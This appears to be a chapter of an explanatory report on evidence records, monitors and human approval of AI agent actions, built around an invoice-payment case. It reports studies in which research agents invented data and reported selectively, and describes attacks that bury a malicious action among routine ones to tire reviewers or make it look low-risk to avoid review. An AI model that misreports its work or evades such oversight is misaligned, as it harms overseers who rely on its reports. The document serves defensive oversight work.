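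A quotation can be real but attached to the wrong claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this with a record that links the exact words of the claim, the passage, the version of the source and the steps that led to the answer. In one test, they moved valid records to claims they didn't belong to. Software that checked the combined record caught 99% of these swaps, compared with 18% for software that checked the citation and the log separately, which missed most swaps because the citation and the log were each valid.

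Even the combined record doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. In a smaller test, Hu and colleagues made 144 records with faults such as an altered quotation or the wrong document version, and the software rejected them all. But it accepted all 16 intact records whose passage did not support the claim. It used a crude rule for support, accepting any claim that shared at least half its words with the passage.

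Under that rule, a clause that reads "payment is due thirty days after acceptance, not on delivery" would count as support for the claim "payment is due on delivery," because it contains every word of the claim. Software that judges meaning can do better, but it also makes mistakes. An exact quotation mainly saves the manager time finding the passage.

### An expiry time for evidence

Some evidence stops being true even though no one has altered it. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard for describing where data came from, provides a way to record when an item came into existence and when it stopped being valid. For example, a voucher for a two-for-one beer offer that runs from 7 to 8 p.m. still exists at 8:01 but is worthless.

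An account check could expire in the same way. If the company accepts such checks for an hour and one ran at 10:02 a.m., an approval prompt shown at 4 p.m. would mark it as expired, or the application would run it again.

How long a result should stay valid depends on how fast the facts change. Suppose colleagues pay 1% of open invoices by hand during each eight-hour day. A six-hour-old result that lists an invoice as unpaid is wrong about 0.75% of the time, and a one-minute-old result about 0.002% of the time. Bank accounts change owners much less often, so a check of ownership could stay valid for longer. Very short periods require more lookups, which matters if each one costs money.

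The recorder's clock should supply the time stamp, since an agent can enter a false time. Even an accurate time stamp shows only when the agent ran the check. If the lookup service updates its data once a week, a check that ran a minute ago can return a six-day-old answer. An expiry time doesn't replace the final check just before the payment.

### From the account number back to the email

For the manager, the most useful fact about account 0937 may be that it appears only in the email. Showing this requires a *lineage* record, which links an output to the inputs it came from.

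W3C's standard describes lineage in terms of entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing, such as the contract or the payment call. An *activity*, such as drafting the call, happens over time, uses some entities and generates others. An *agent* is any person, organization or software that bears responsibility, so the term covers more than AI systems. In the payment case, the drafting activity used the invoice, the contract and the email, and generated the payment call. A *derivation* would link the account number in the call to the email.

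A log can show that an agent used an email but not that a number it reports came from that email. In W3C's example, a painter uses some paint by mixing it but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting is not derived from that paint. The W3C standard does not specify how to establish that one thing was derived from another.

Software can easily check an account number by searching everything the agent opened for the same digits. If they appear nowhere, the agent may have invented them. This search doesn't work for a sentence that summarizes five emails. Hossain and colleagues' system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, treats every input the agent used to write a new file as a source of that file. This keeps every sensitive source in the record, but it can also cause a false alarm about a source that contributed nothing.

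Other systems use a language model to link the steps in an agent's record. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that copies the record of a coding agent's session unchanged. A language model then groups the steps and links them with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can trace a claim in the final report back to the commands and files behind it.

In one example, an agent added a function to the software library NetworkX, and the code passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The agent mentioned one passing run in its final report, but the map showed which test covered which behavior.

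The map can be wrong because the model interprets the steps, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records one click away. They warn that the software that captures events during a session may miss some tool calls, so they also rely on the full transcript. They demonstrated the program on two sessions and did not test whether it helps reviewers catch errors.

A correct link can also make an action seem justified when it isn't. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes what influenced an action from what justifies it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause a payment without justifying it. The survey also recommends recording whether each link came from the software that ran the step, from somebody's later judgment or from the agent itself, and it treats the agent's statements as the weakest. If the prompt showed where each link came from, the manager would know which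 links to question.

### One approval for one action

Records of the evidence don't help if the payment changes after the manager approves it. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of a 2018 EU regulation, addresses this problem. When the law requires a customer to confirm a payment with strong authentication, the payment provider must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The confirmation code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates the code. The FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* sets the same rule in Britain.

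An approval system for agents could follow the same steps. When the manager clicks "approve", the application stores a hash of the complete payment call. Just before the payment runs, it recalculates the hash. If the amount or account number has changed, the approval lapses and the manager has to decide again.

However, the application has to hash the right details. The European Banking Authority (EBA) notes that the regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee. A code can leave out the account number if it still meets the rule's requirements. If an agent's call identifies the supplier only by its record number, the application would have to look up the account number each time and include it in the hash.

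According to another EBA answer, the code for a batch of payments must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, that rule would not catch a swap of two suppliers' amounts, because the total and the payees would stay the same. A manager who approves forty invoices with one click would need an approval tied to each supplier's amount.

The hash also has to cover the call that runs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* that software between the model and the tool can change a call without notice. They examined 47,828 shell calls from real sessions. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of those that contained code, special character sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error 80.7% of the time.

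Payment calls are simpler than shell commands, so the software between the model and the tool may rarely change them. But if it did, and the application had stored the hash of the call as the model wrote it, the approval would look valid even though a different command ran. The final comparison should therefore happen just before the tool runs. The log should also record the call at that point, because Yang and colleagues found that judging failures from the agent's recorded steps attributed 95.1% of them to the model, when the software in between had caused more than half.

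### What each record can reveal

The table sets these records against the four kinds of faulty evidence and against a change to the action after approval.

| Record | Fabricated | Unsupported | Selective | Stale | Action changed after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted recorder's log | Yes, for invented tool calls and results | Only when the agent misreports a result | Shows what the agent saw and left out | Shows when each check ran | Only afterwards |
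| Content hash | No | No | No | Detects a changed file, but not a newer one elsewhere | Only if the action includes the file |
| Exact quotation match | Yes, for invented quotations | No, but takes the approver to the passage | No | No | No |
| Time stamp and expiry | No | No | No | Yes, for evidence past its limit | No |
| Lineage | Can reveal a value with no source | Shows which source to read | Shows which inputs the agent used | Shows which conclusions rest on an expired source | No |
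| Approval tied to the action | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Evidence can pass all these checks and still be false. Suppose an impostor sent the email with the new bank details. The email is in the mailbox, its hash matches, it is recent, the agent quoted the account number exactly, and the approval covers the account shown on the screen. The payment would still go to the impostor. A signature shows who recorded something and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. Similarly, SLSA's records don't establish that a program's code is good or its producer honest.

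An approval prompt that marked such evidence as "verified" would mislead the manager. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends never using that word by itself. The record should identify who or what checked the evidence, which evidence the checker used, how separate the checker was from the agent and when it stopped checking. For the account check, the prompt could name the lookup service, the time and the exact result. This would take more space than a green check mark, but the manager would learn that the service only compared a name with an account number.

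A complete log can prove that an agent skipped some steps. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) includes a check that a particular tool does not appear in the recorded calls. If the company requires agents to search a supplier's recent emails before accepting new bank details, software could use this kind of check to refuse a payment when no search took place. This works only for omissions the company has anticipated.

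The receipt also can't show whether the agent searched well. An agent might search the mailbox for "new bank details" and find nothing because the supplier's warning reads "our account has not changed". The receipt would correctly record a search with no results. Even a complete log can't prove that the emails the agent never opened contained nothing relevant.

### Four ways to show one request

Approvers might not use such records even if they had them. In a November 2026 study, Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they see the records, and whether it matters how the records are arranged. Their Cumulative Consent Ledger is meant for cases like the spreadsheet of raw invoice rows, where each step looks harmless on its own but together they break the user's instructions.

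The ledger's screen first shows the user's original restriction word for word. Next come the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted recorder. The combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one appears above the approval buttons. In the invoice case, the approver reads there that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The approver can open the recorded events behind this statement. The screen does not indicate whether the action breaks the restriction, so the approver has to judge that.

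The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about email, shared documents or purchasing, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. The history and the ledger arranged the same facts differently.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
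|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original restriction and full history added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger: same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 out of 120 with the first display to 39 out of 120 with the third, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. But the third display added both the user's restriction and the history, so it's unclear which helped more. People using the first two displays couldn't see the restriction on the screen, so they had little basis for spotting some of the violations. Repeating the user's instructions in the prompt would be much easier than building a full history,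 so it would be worth testing by itself.

The benefit of reorganizing the same facts is less certain. The ledger group approved 29 unsafe requests and the history group approved 39. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced the rate of unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may therefore prevent many unsafe approvals, make no difference, or add a few. The improvement in comprehension was uncertain too. The evidence that the ledger saved time was somewhat stronger, with an estimate of 5.4 seconds and a 95% interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

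The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests (23%) with each display. That is below the history group's overall rate, so people did not find these cases unusually hard. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too short to explain how information passed through several files, and that a diagram might work better. With only 30 decisions per display, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

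### If unsafe requests were rare

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a much higher share than in ordinary work. If 2% of payments were unsafe, 1,000 payments would include 20 unsafe ones. At the study's approval rates, managers would approve 11 of those 20 with the short description and about 5 with the ledger. But they would also refuse more safe payments with the ledger, about 139 compared with 82.

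The ledger would stop about six more unsafe payments, saving about $31,000 at $5,000 each. Reading the longer display would take nearly five extra hours, or about $280 at $60 an hour, and someone would have to sort out 57 more wrongly refused payments. On these figures, the ledger would be well worth having. Compared with the plain history, however, it would stop fewer than two more unsafe payments and refuse about 16 more safe ones, and the study is too small to establish either difference.

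The rates would probably be different for managers, though. These volunteers saw six unsafe requests in about 20 minutes, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that a manager who rarely saw such requests would miss a larger share of them. The manager might also refuse fewer safe payments after several months with the ledger.

The study also doesn't show how people would handle false evidence, because every fact on the screen was true. Hossain and colleagues say that wrong or incomplete summaries need to be tested next. A confident statement that an attachment contained only totals could lead people to approve a file that contained the raw rows. The listed measures don't include whether people opened the events behind the statement. If few did, people would probably miss a wrong summary.

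### When the software has to find the consequence

In practice, software called a monitor would have to work out the combined effect before the ledger could show it. Hossain and colleagues tested theirs separately, without human participants, on 120 checkpoints where the pending action broke a restriction and 120 where it didn't. It flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and reported that it didn't have enough evidence to judge the other six. It raised five false alarms.

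The monitor found 38 of the 40 violations that were visible in the action itself, but did slightly worse on those that depended on earlier steps, finding 69 of 80. Without the links between files, it found only 48 of those 80. When it kept the links but did not compare actions with the user's restriction, it found 30 and raised more false alarms, so generic warnings about sensitive data were a poor substitute for the user's own instructions.

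The researchers also let the monitor automatically block actions by two agents, each built on a different small model. In 120 runs per agent designed to lead it astray, blocking reduced the number with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 safe runs. A company may therefore not need a person to decide on clear violations.

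These results depend on complete records. When the monitor received only part of the log, it found 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps (63.8%). This measure counts a report of missing evidence as a miss, and Hossain and colleagues don't say how many of the other 29 violations came with such a report. With partial records, blocking every action for which the monitor lacked evidence reduced the share of safe runs that finished to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing such cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing, but they have not tested whether people would then find that evidence or approve the action without it.

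## Automated checks, fewer requests and planted errors

With good records, software can do some of the manager's checking before the manager sees a request. A company can also send fewer requests, so that each gets more attention, or plant false evidence in a few of them to find out how much of it the manager catches.

### Checking a reference

A full reference check has three steps. Software first looks for the source by requesting a web address or searching the company's files. It then retrieves the text. Finally, it checks whether the text supports the claim, usually with a language model, as in the citation audits.

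Rao and colleagues built a tool called urlhealth for the first step. It requests each page and looks for an archived copy, as in their audit, and marks an address "unknown" if it can't classify it. They gave it to three models answering 435 expert questions so the models could check and replace their own links.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool | Proposed links that the tool couldn't classify |
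|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the last column doesn't show every failure. The tool marks a link "unknown" when it meets a paywall, a timeout or a site that blocks automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown pages in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for each model, about 2% of the links that Claude and GPT-5.1 proposed were dead but marked "unknown", which is more than the share the tool reported as broken.

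The tool also needs a model that acts on its results. In a preliminary test, the small model GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still broken.

A model can pass a link check by replacing a dead link with any page that opens, whether or not the page supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues found that most links already worked, and that the main problem was whether the pages supported the claims. Software that checks support is less reliable than software that checks links. Rao and colleagues cite one such tool, SemanticCite, which judges support with 84% accuracy and works only when it can open the source. If its errors were independent, it would judge all three citations in an approval prompt correctly about 59% of the time.

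### Checking the work behind a report

Software can use fixed rules to check some claims an agent makes about its own work. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares the numbers in a research paper with the experiment logs. In seven showcase papers by an AI research system, the program flagged 25 table entries that either had no log behind them or were better than the log showed. A fixed rule avoids the kind of misreading a language model might make, but it can't show whether the experiment was sensible.

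Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tried using a language model for that kind of judgment in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, the study that found invented data and selective reporting in Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the fault. The agents seldom committed some of the faults on their own, so the researchers inserted those by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash then looked for the fault, either in the finished paper alone or in the paper together with the logs and code.

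| Fault | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms | Caught with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a flattering benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Choosing a flattering measure of success | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best of several runs | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

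Given only the paper, the model flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, and 51.4% of its verdicts were right. With the logs and code, it caught close to 80% of the faults, and 74.0% of its verdicts were right. It did worst on selective reporting, where it still missed a third of the cases.

The false alarms would matter more in a finance department than in this test, where half the projects were faulty. Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 payments, 20 of them unsafe. The checker would flag about 16 unsafe payments and 294 safe ones, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real. The manager might soon dismiss the alarms as readily as the prompts. Still, only about four of the 690 payments that passed would be unsafe, or 0.6% instead of 2%.

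Newer systems do better on research logs. In *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026), one model reads a log in segments and proposes problems, while another verifies each proposal and looks for anything missed. On 60 expert-annotated logs averaging about 800 steps, the system found 83.3% of the problems, and 87.1% of its findings were correct. But nearly every research log contains problems (the system found some in 299 of another 300), so the share of correct findings would probably be much lower for payments that are mostly sound.

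### When the checker repeats the agent's mistake

A checker is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent misreads one contract clause in ten. A checker that misses a fifth of those errors would leave 2% of clauses wrong. If the checker runs on the same model as the agent and repeats seven in ten of the misreadings, it would leave 7% wrong. The manager would see two systems agreeing in either case and have no way to tell which error rate applied.

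Siow and colleagues use models from different companies for this reason, citing earlier research that models favor their own output. The verifying model's ability also matters. When they replaced it with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of problems found fell by 28.9 percentage points, although the two models still came from different companies.

Shared blind spots can also distort measurements of how well a checker works. In another test, Siow and colleagues monitored agents as they worked and told them about problems to fix. The average number of problems left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4 per run. The same model, GLM-5.3, both monitored the agents and helped count the remaining problems, so a problem it can't recognize would go unfixed and uncounted.

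*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted false claims among those reported by three research agents and asked three versions of GPT-5.6 to find them. With the detailed provenance that DiscoveryAgent records, the strongest version scored 0.965, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Scores were lower on the records of the other two agents. In one case, all three versions failed to notice that a report had dropped a warning about the agent using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it.

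A checker that sees only the agent's summary has a worse problem, because the agent chose the evidence. Even a completely different model would find "account check succeeded" consistent with the rest of the prompt. Luo and colleagues' results for reviews based on the paper alone show how little a reviewer can do in that position. The checker therefore needs to retrieve the trusted recorder's log and the original documents itself.

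### Attention as a limited budget

Even an accurate checker doesn't help much if the manager is too tired to consider its warnings. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models attention as a budget that shrinks with each request. Software gives every action a risk score, and only actions at or above a threshold go to a reviewer, while the rest run without approval. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%.

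Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, 83 of which he had labeled as needing approval or blocking. When the reviewer saw all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, including those that ran without review. With a reviewer who stayed fresh for 50 requests, sending the riskiest 72% worked best, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through instead of 39%.

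No people reviewed actions in this study. Turan acknowledges that the benefit of sending reviewers fewer requests follows from the assumption that they tire. The study also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, which is more doubtful. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even when it came early in the session, so rest might not have helped them much. The risk labels are also debatable. When Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, the cautious one called 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

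In the model, a company that asks for fewer approvals gives up the chance for a manager to stop unsafe payments that software passes. Suppose a manager who sees all 1,000 payments stops 8 of the 20 unsafe ones, a catch rate of 40%. The company then lets software pass 800 low-risk payments, 3 of them unsafe. The manager now sees 17 unsafe payments and has to stop more than 8 of them, or over 47%, for fewer unsafe payments to go through than before.

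At 20 seconds per prompt, the change would save about four and a half hours, worth $270 at $60 an hour. One additional unsafe payment costing $5,000 would outweigh that saving. In Yan's experiment, people who received fewer requests were no stricter with those that remained, so a company shouldn't assume that the catch rate will rise enough to compensate.

No person sees the three unsafe payments in the automatic group before the money leaves. The company can limit the damage by always requiring a person's approval for payments that involve large amounts or new bank details. It can also review some of the automatic payments afterwards, but a random sample of 100 out of the 800 would miss all three unsafe payments about two-thirds of the time.

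Turan also simulates an attacker who buries one malicious action among routine ones. If the software sends about 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions tire the reviewer enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. If it sends about 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 routine actions. But the simulation covers only malicious actions that reach the reviewer, and an attacker who can make the action look low-risk can avoid review.

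Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who approve agents' actions. Rotation would spread the requests over more people, and someone would still see every action before it runs, but the company would have to pay for their time.

### When to interrupt

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied the timing of requests with real people. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. When something went wrong, users typically confirmed the error, traced it to a step, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

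Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that places checks to minimize the expected total time. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of error. It has a 36% chance of finishing without an error, so a user who checks only at the end will often have to redo a lot of work. If the user checks after every five steps, each check has a 77% chance of finding no new error, and an error means redoing at most five steps. More frequent checks would reduce rework but take more of the user's time.

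In the main experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, both with the model's checks and with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. These checks involved more requests than a single final check, so the experiment supports timing requests better rather than simply making fewer.

The main results measure time and user preference, not how many harmful actions were stopped. In the model, the user can repair an error by redoing steps. That suits a spreadsheet, but a payment to an impersonator may be impossible to reverse. A company could use such a schedule while the agent gathers invoices and still require approval immediately before each payment.

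### Planting a false citation

A company can test whether its own managers check the evidence by planting an error in a case where it already knows the right answer. None of the methods above test this.

Suppose the company takes a genuine invoice and prepares an approval prompt that cites a supplier email from March 3 that doesn't exist. The approval software marks the request as a test, hides that mark from the manager and the agent, and blocks the payment whatever the manager clicks. If the manager approves, the software records a miss and explains the error. If the manager refuses, it asks for the reason, because a manager who refuses over the amount may not have looked for the email. The genuine request then goes through the normal process so that the supplier gets paid.

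The block has to work outside the agent's control, and the company should test it with an account that can't receive money. The company also needs to plant more than one kind of fault, because a manager who catches invented emails may never open a contract to see whether it supports a claim. To test for selective evidence, the company could put a supplier's warning in the mailbox and leave it out of the prompt. It should record each test so that nobody later mistakes the planted warning for a real one.

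*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of test for banks and other financial firms. Firms would periodically inject materially wrong proposals, intercept them before they take effect and measure how many the reviewers catch. If the results showed that reviewers approve by reflex, the firm could no longer say that a person approves every material action, even if the software requires a click. It would have to classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help when needed. The paper is a draft for comment, so it doesn't yet show what catch rates firms would find.

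Airports have long used a version of this method called threat image projection. Software inserts an image of a weapon or other banned item into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it and then reveals that it was a test. The practice shows that an organization can test people during real work without creating a real danger. We can't use screeners' results to estimate how many false citations a finance manager would catch, because searching an image is a different task from checking a document. The manager also handles only forty invoices a week, which is too few to include as many tests as screeners take.

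Developers also use planted errors to test automated reviewers. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of eight models on scientific code. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects, but rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound pieces of code. A company testing its managers also needs to count the legitimate payments they refuse.

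### What thirty tests can show

Suppose the company plants 30 errors and its managers catch 24, or 80%. If the tests are independent and equally hard, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%, so the managers could be missing anywhere from about 10% to 37% of errors. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 250 tests. At one test a week, 30 tests would take seven months and 250 would take nearly five years.

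Pooling several managers' results gives an answer sooner but can hide large differences between managers. If five managers each took six tests, a total of 24 out of 30 could mean that four caught everything and the fifth caught nothing. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split, with many people checking every answer and many checking none. The company should therefore look at each person's results, although six tests can reveal only extreme cases. A manager who catches 80% of errors on average would miss at least two out of six about a third of the time.

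Small numbers also make it hard to judge whether a new prompt design helps. If managers caught 24 of 30 planted errors with the old design and 27 of 30 with the new one, chance could easily explain the difference.

### Time, refusals and edits

Hsu and colleagues also suggest that firms track how long people take to approve, how often they refuse and how often they edit a proposal. Approval software can record these measures across every request without planted errors, but none of them shows whether the manager caught an error.

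Approval times, refusal rates and edits may not show whether a manager checked the evidence. A prompt may stay open for six minutes because the manager is reading the contract or is at lunch, while a manager who negotiated the contract may need only ten seconds. The refusal rate can fall because the agent makes fewer bad requests or because the manager has stopped reading them. Edits may only correct the wording of a payment note. People who know that their employer tracks these figures can also wait a little longer or make a trivial change.

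The logs are better at revealing that nobody checked, for instance when a manager approves forty payments in two minutes.

### When approvers recognize the tests

Planted errors measure ordinary checking only if approvers can't tell them from ordinary requests. Managers may notice that the tests always arrive on Monday, name unfamiliar suppliers or are worded slightly differently from the agent's requests. They could then catch planted errors while still approving real errors, and the 80% would measure how well they recognize tests.

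Artificial errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Rao and colleagues cite a reference checker, CiteAudit, that was 97% accurate on generated test cases but 90% on real ones. A company can reduce the difference by copying faults that its agent has actually made, varying their timing and difficulty, and retiring a test once managers have discussed it. It can also compare catch rates on new and familiar kinds of test. A much lower rate on the new ones would suggest that managers had learned the old tests.

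Managers can know about the tests, since knowing that any request might be one gives them a reason to check every request. But frequent tests also make errors more common, which weakens the low-prevalence effect. If 20 of 1,000 payments are unsafe and the company adds 20 planted errors, it doubles the number of faults. Managers may then catch a larger share of errors during the tests than they would after the tests stopped.

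A manager who thinks a strange request is a test might also refuse it and tell no one. If the request was real, the impersonator could try again with a colleague. The company should therefore have managers report suspected tests the same way as suspected fraud, and tell them whether a request was a test only after they report it.
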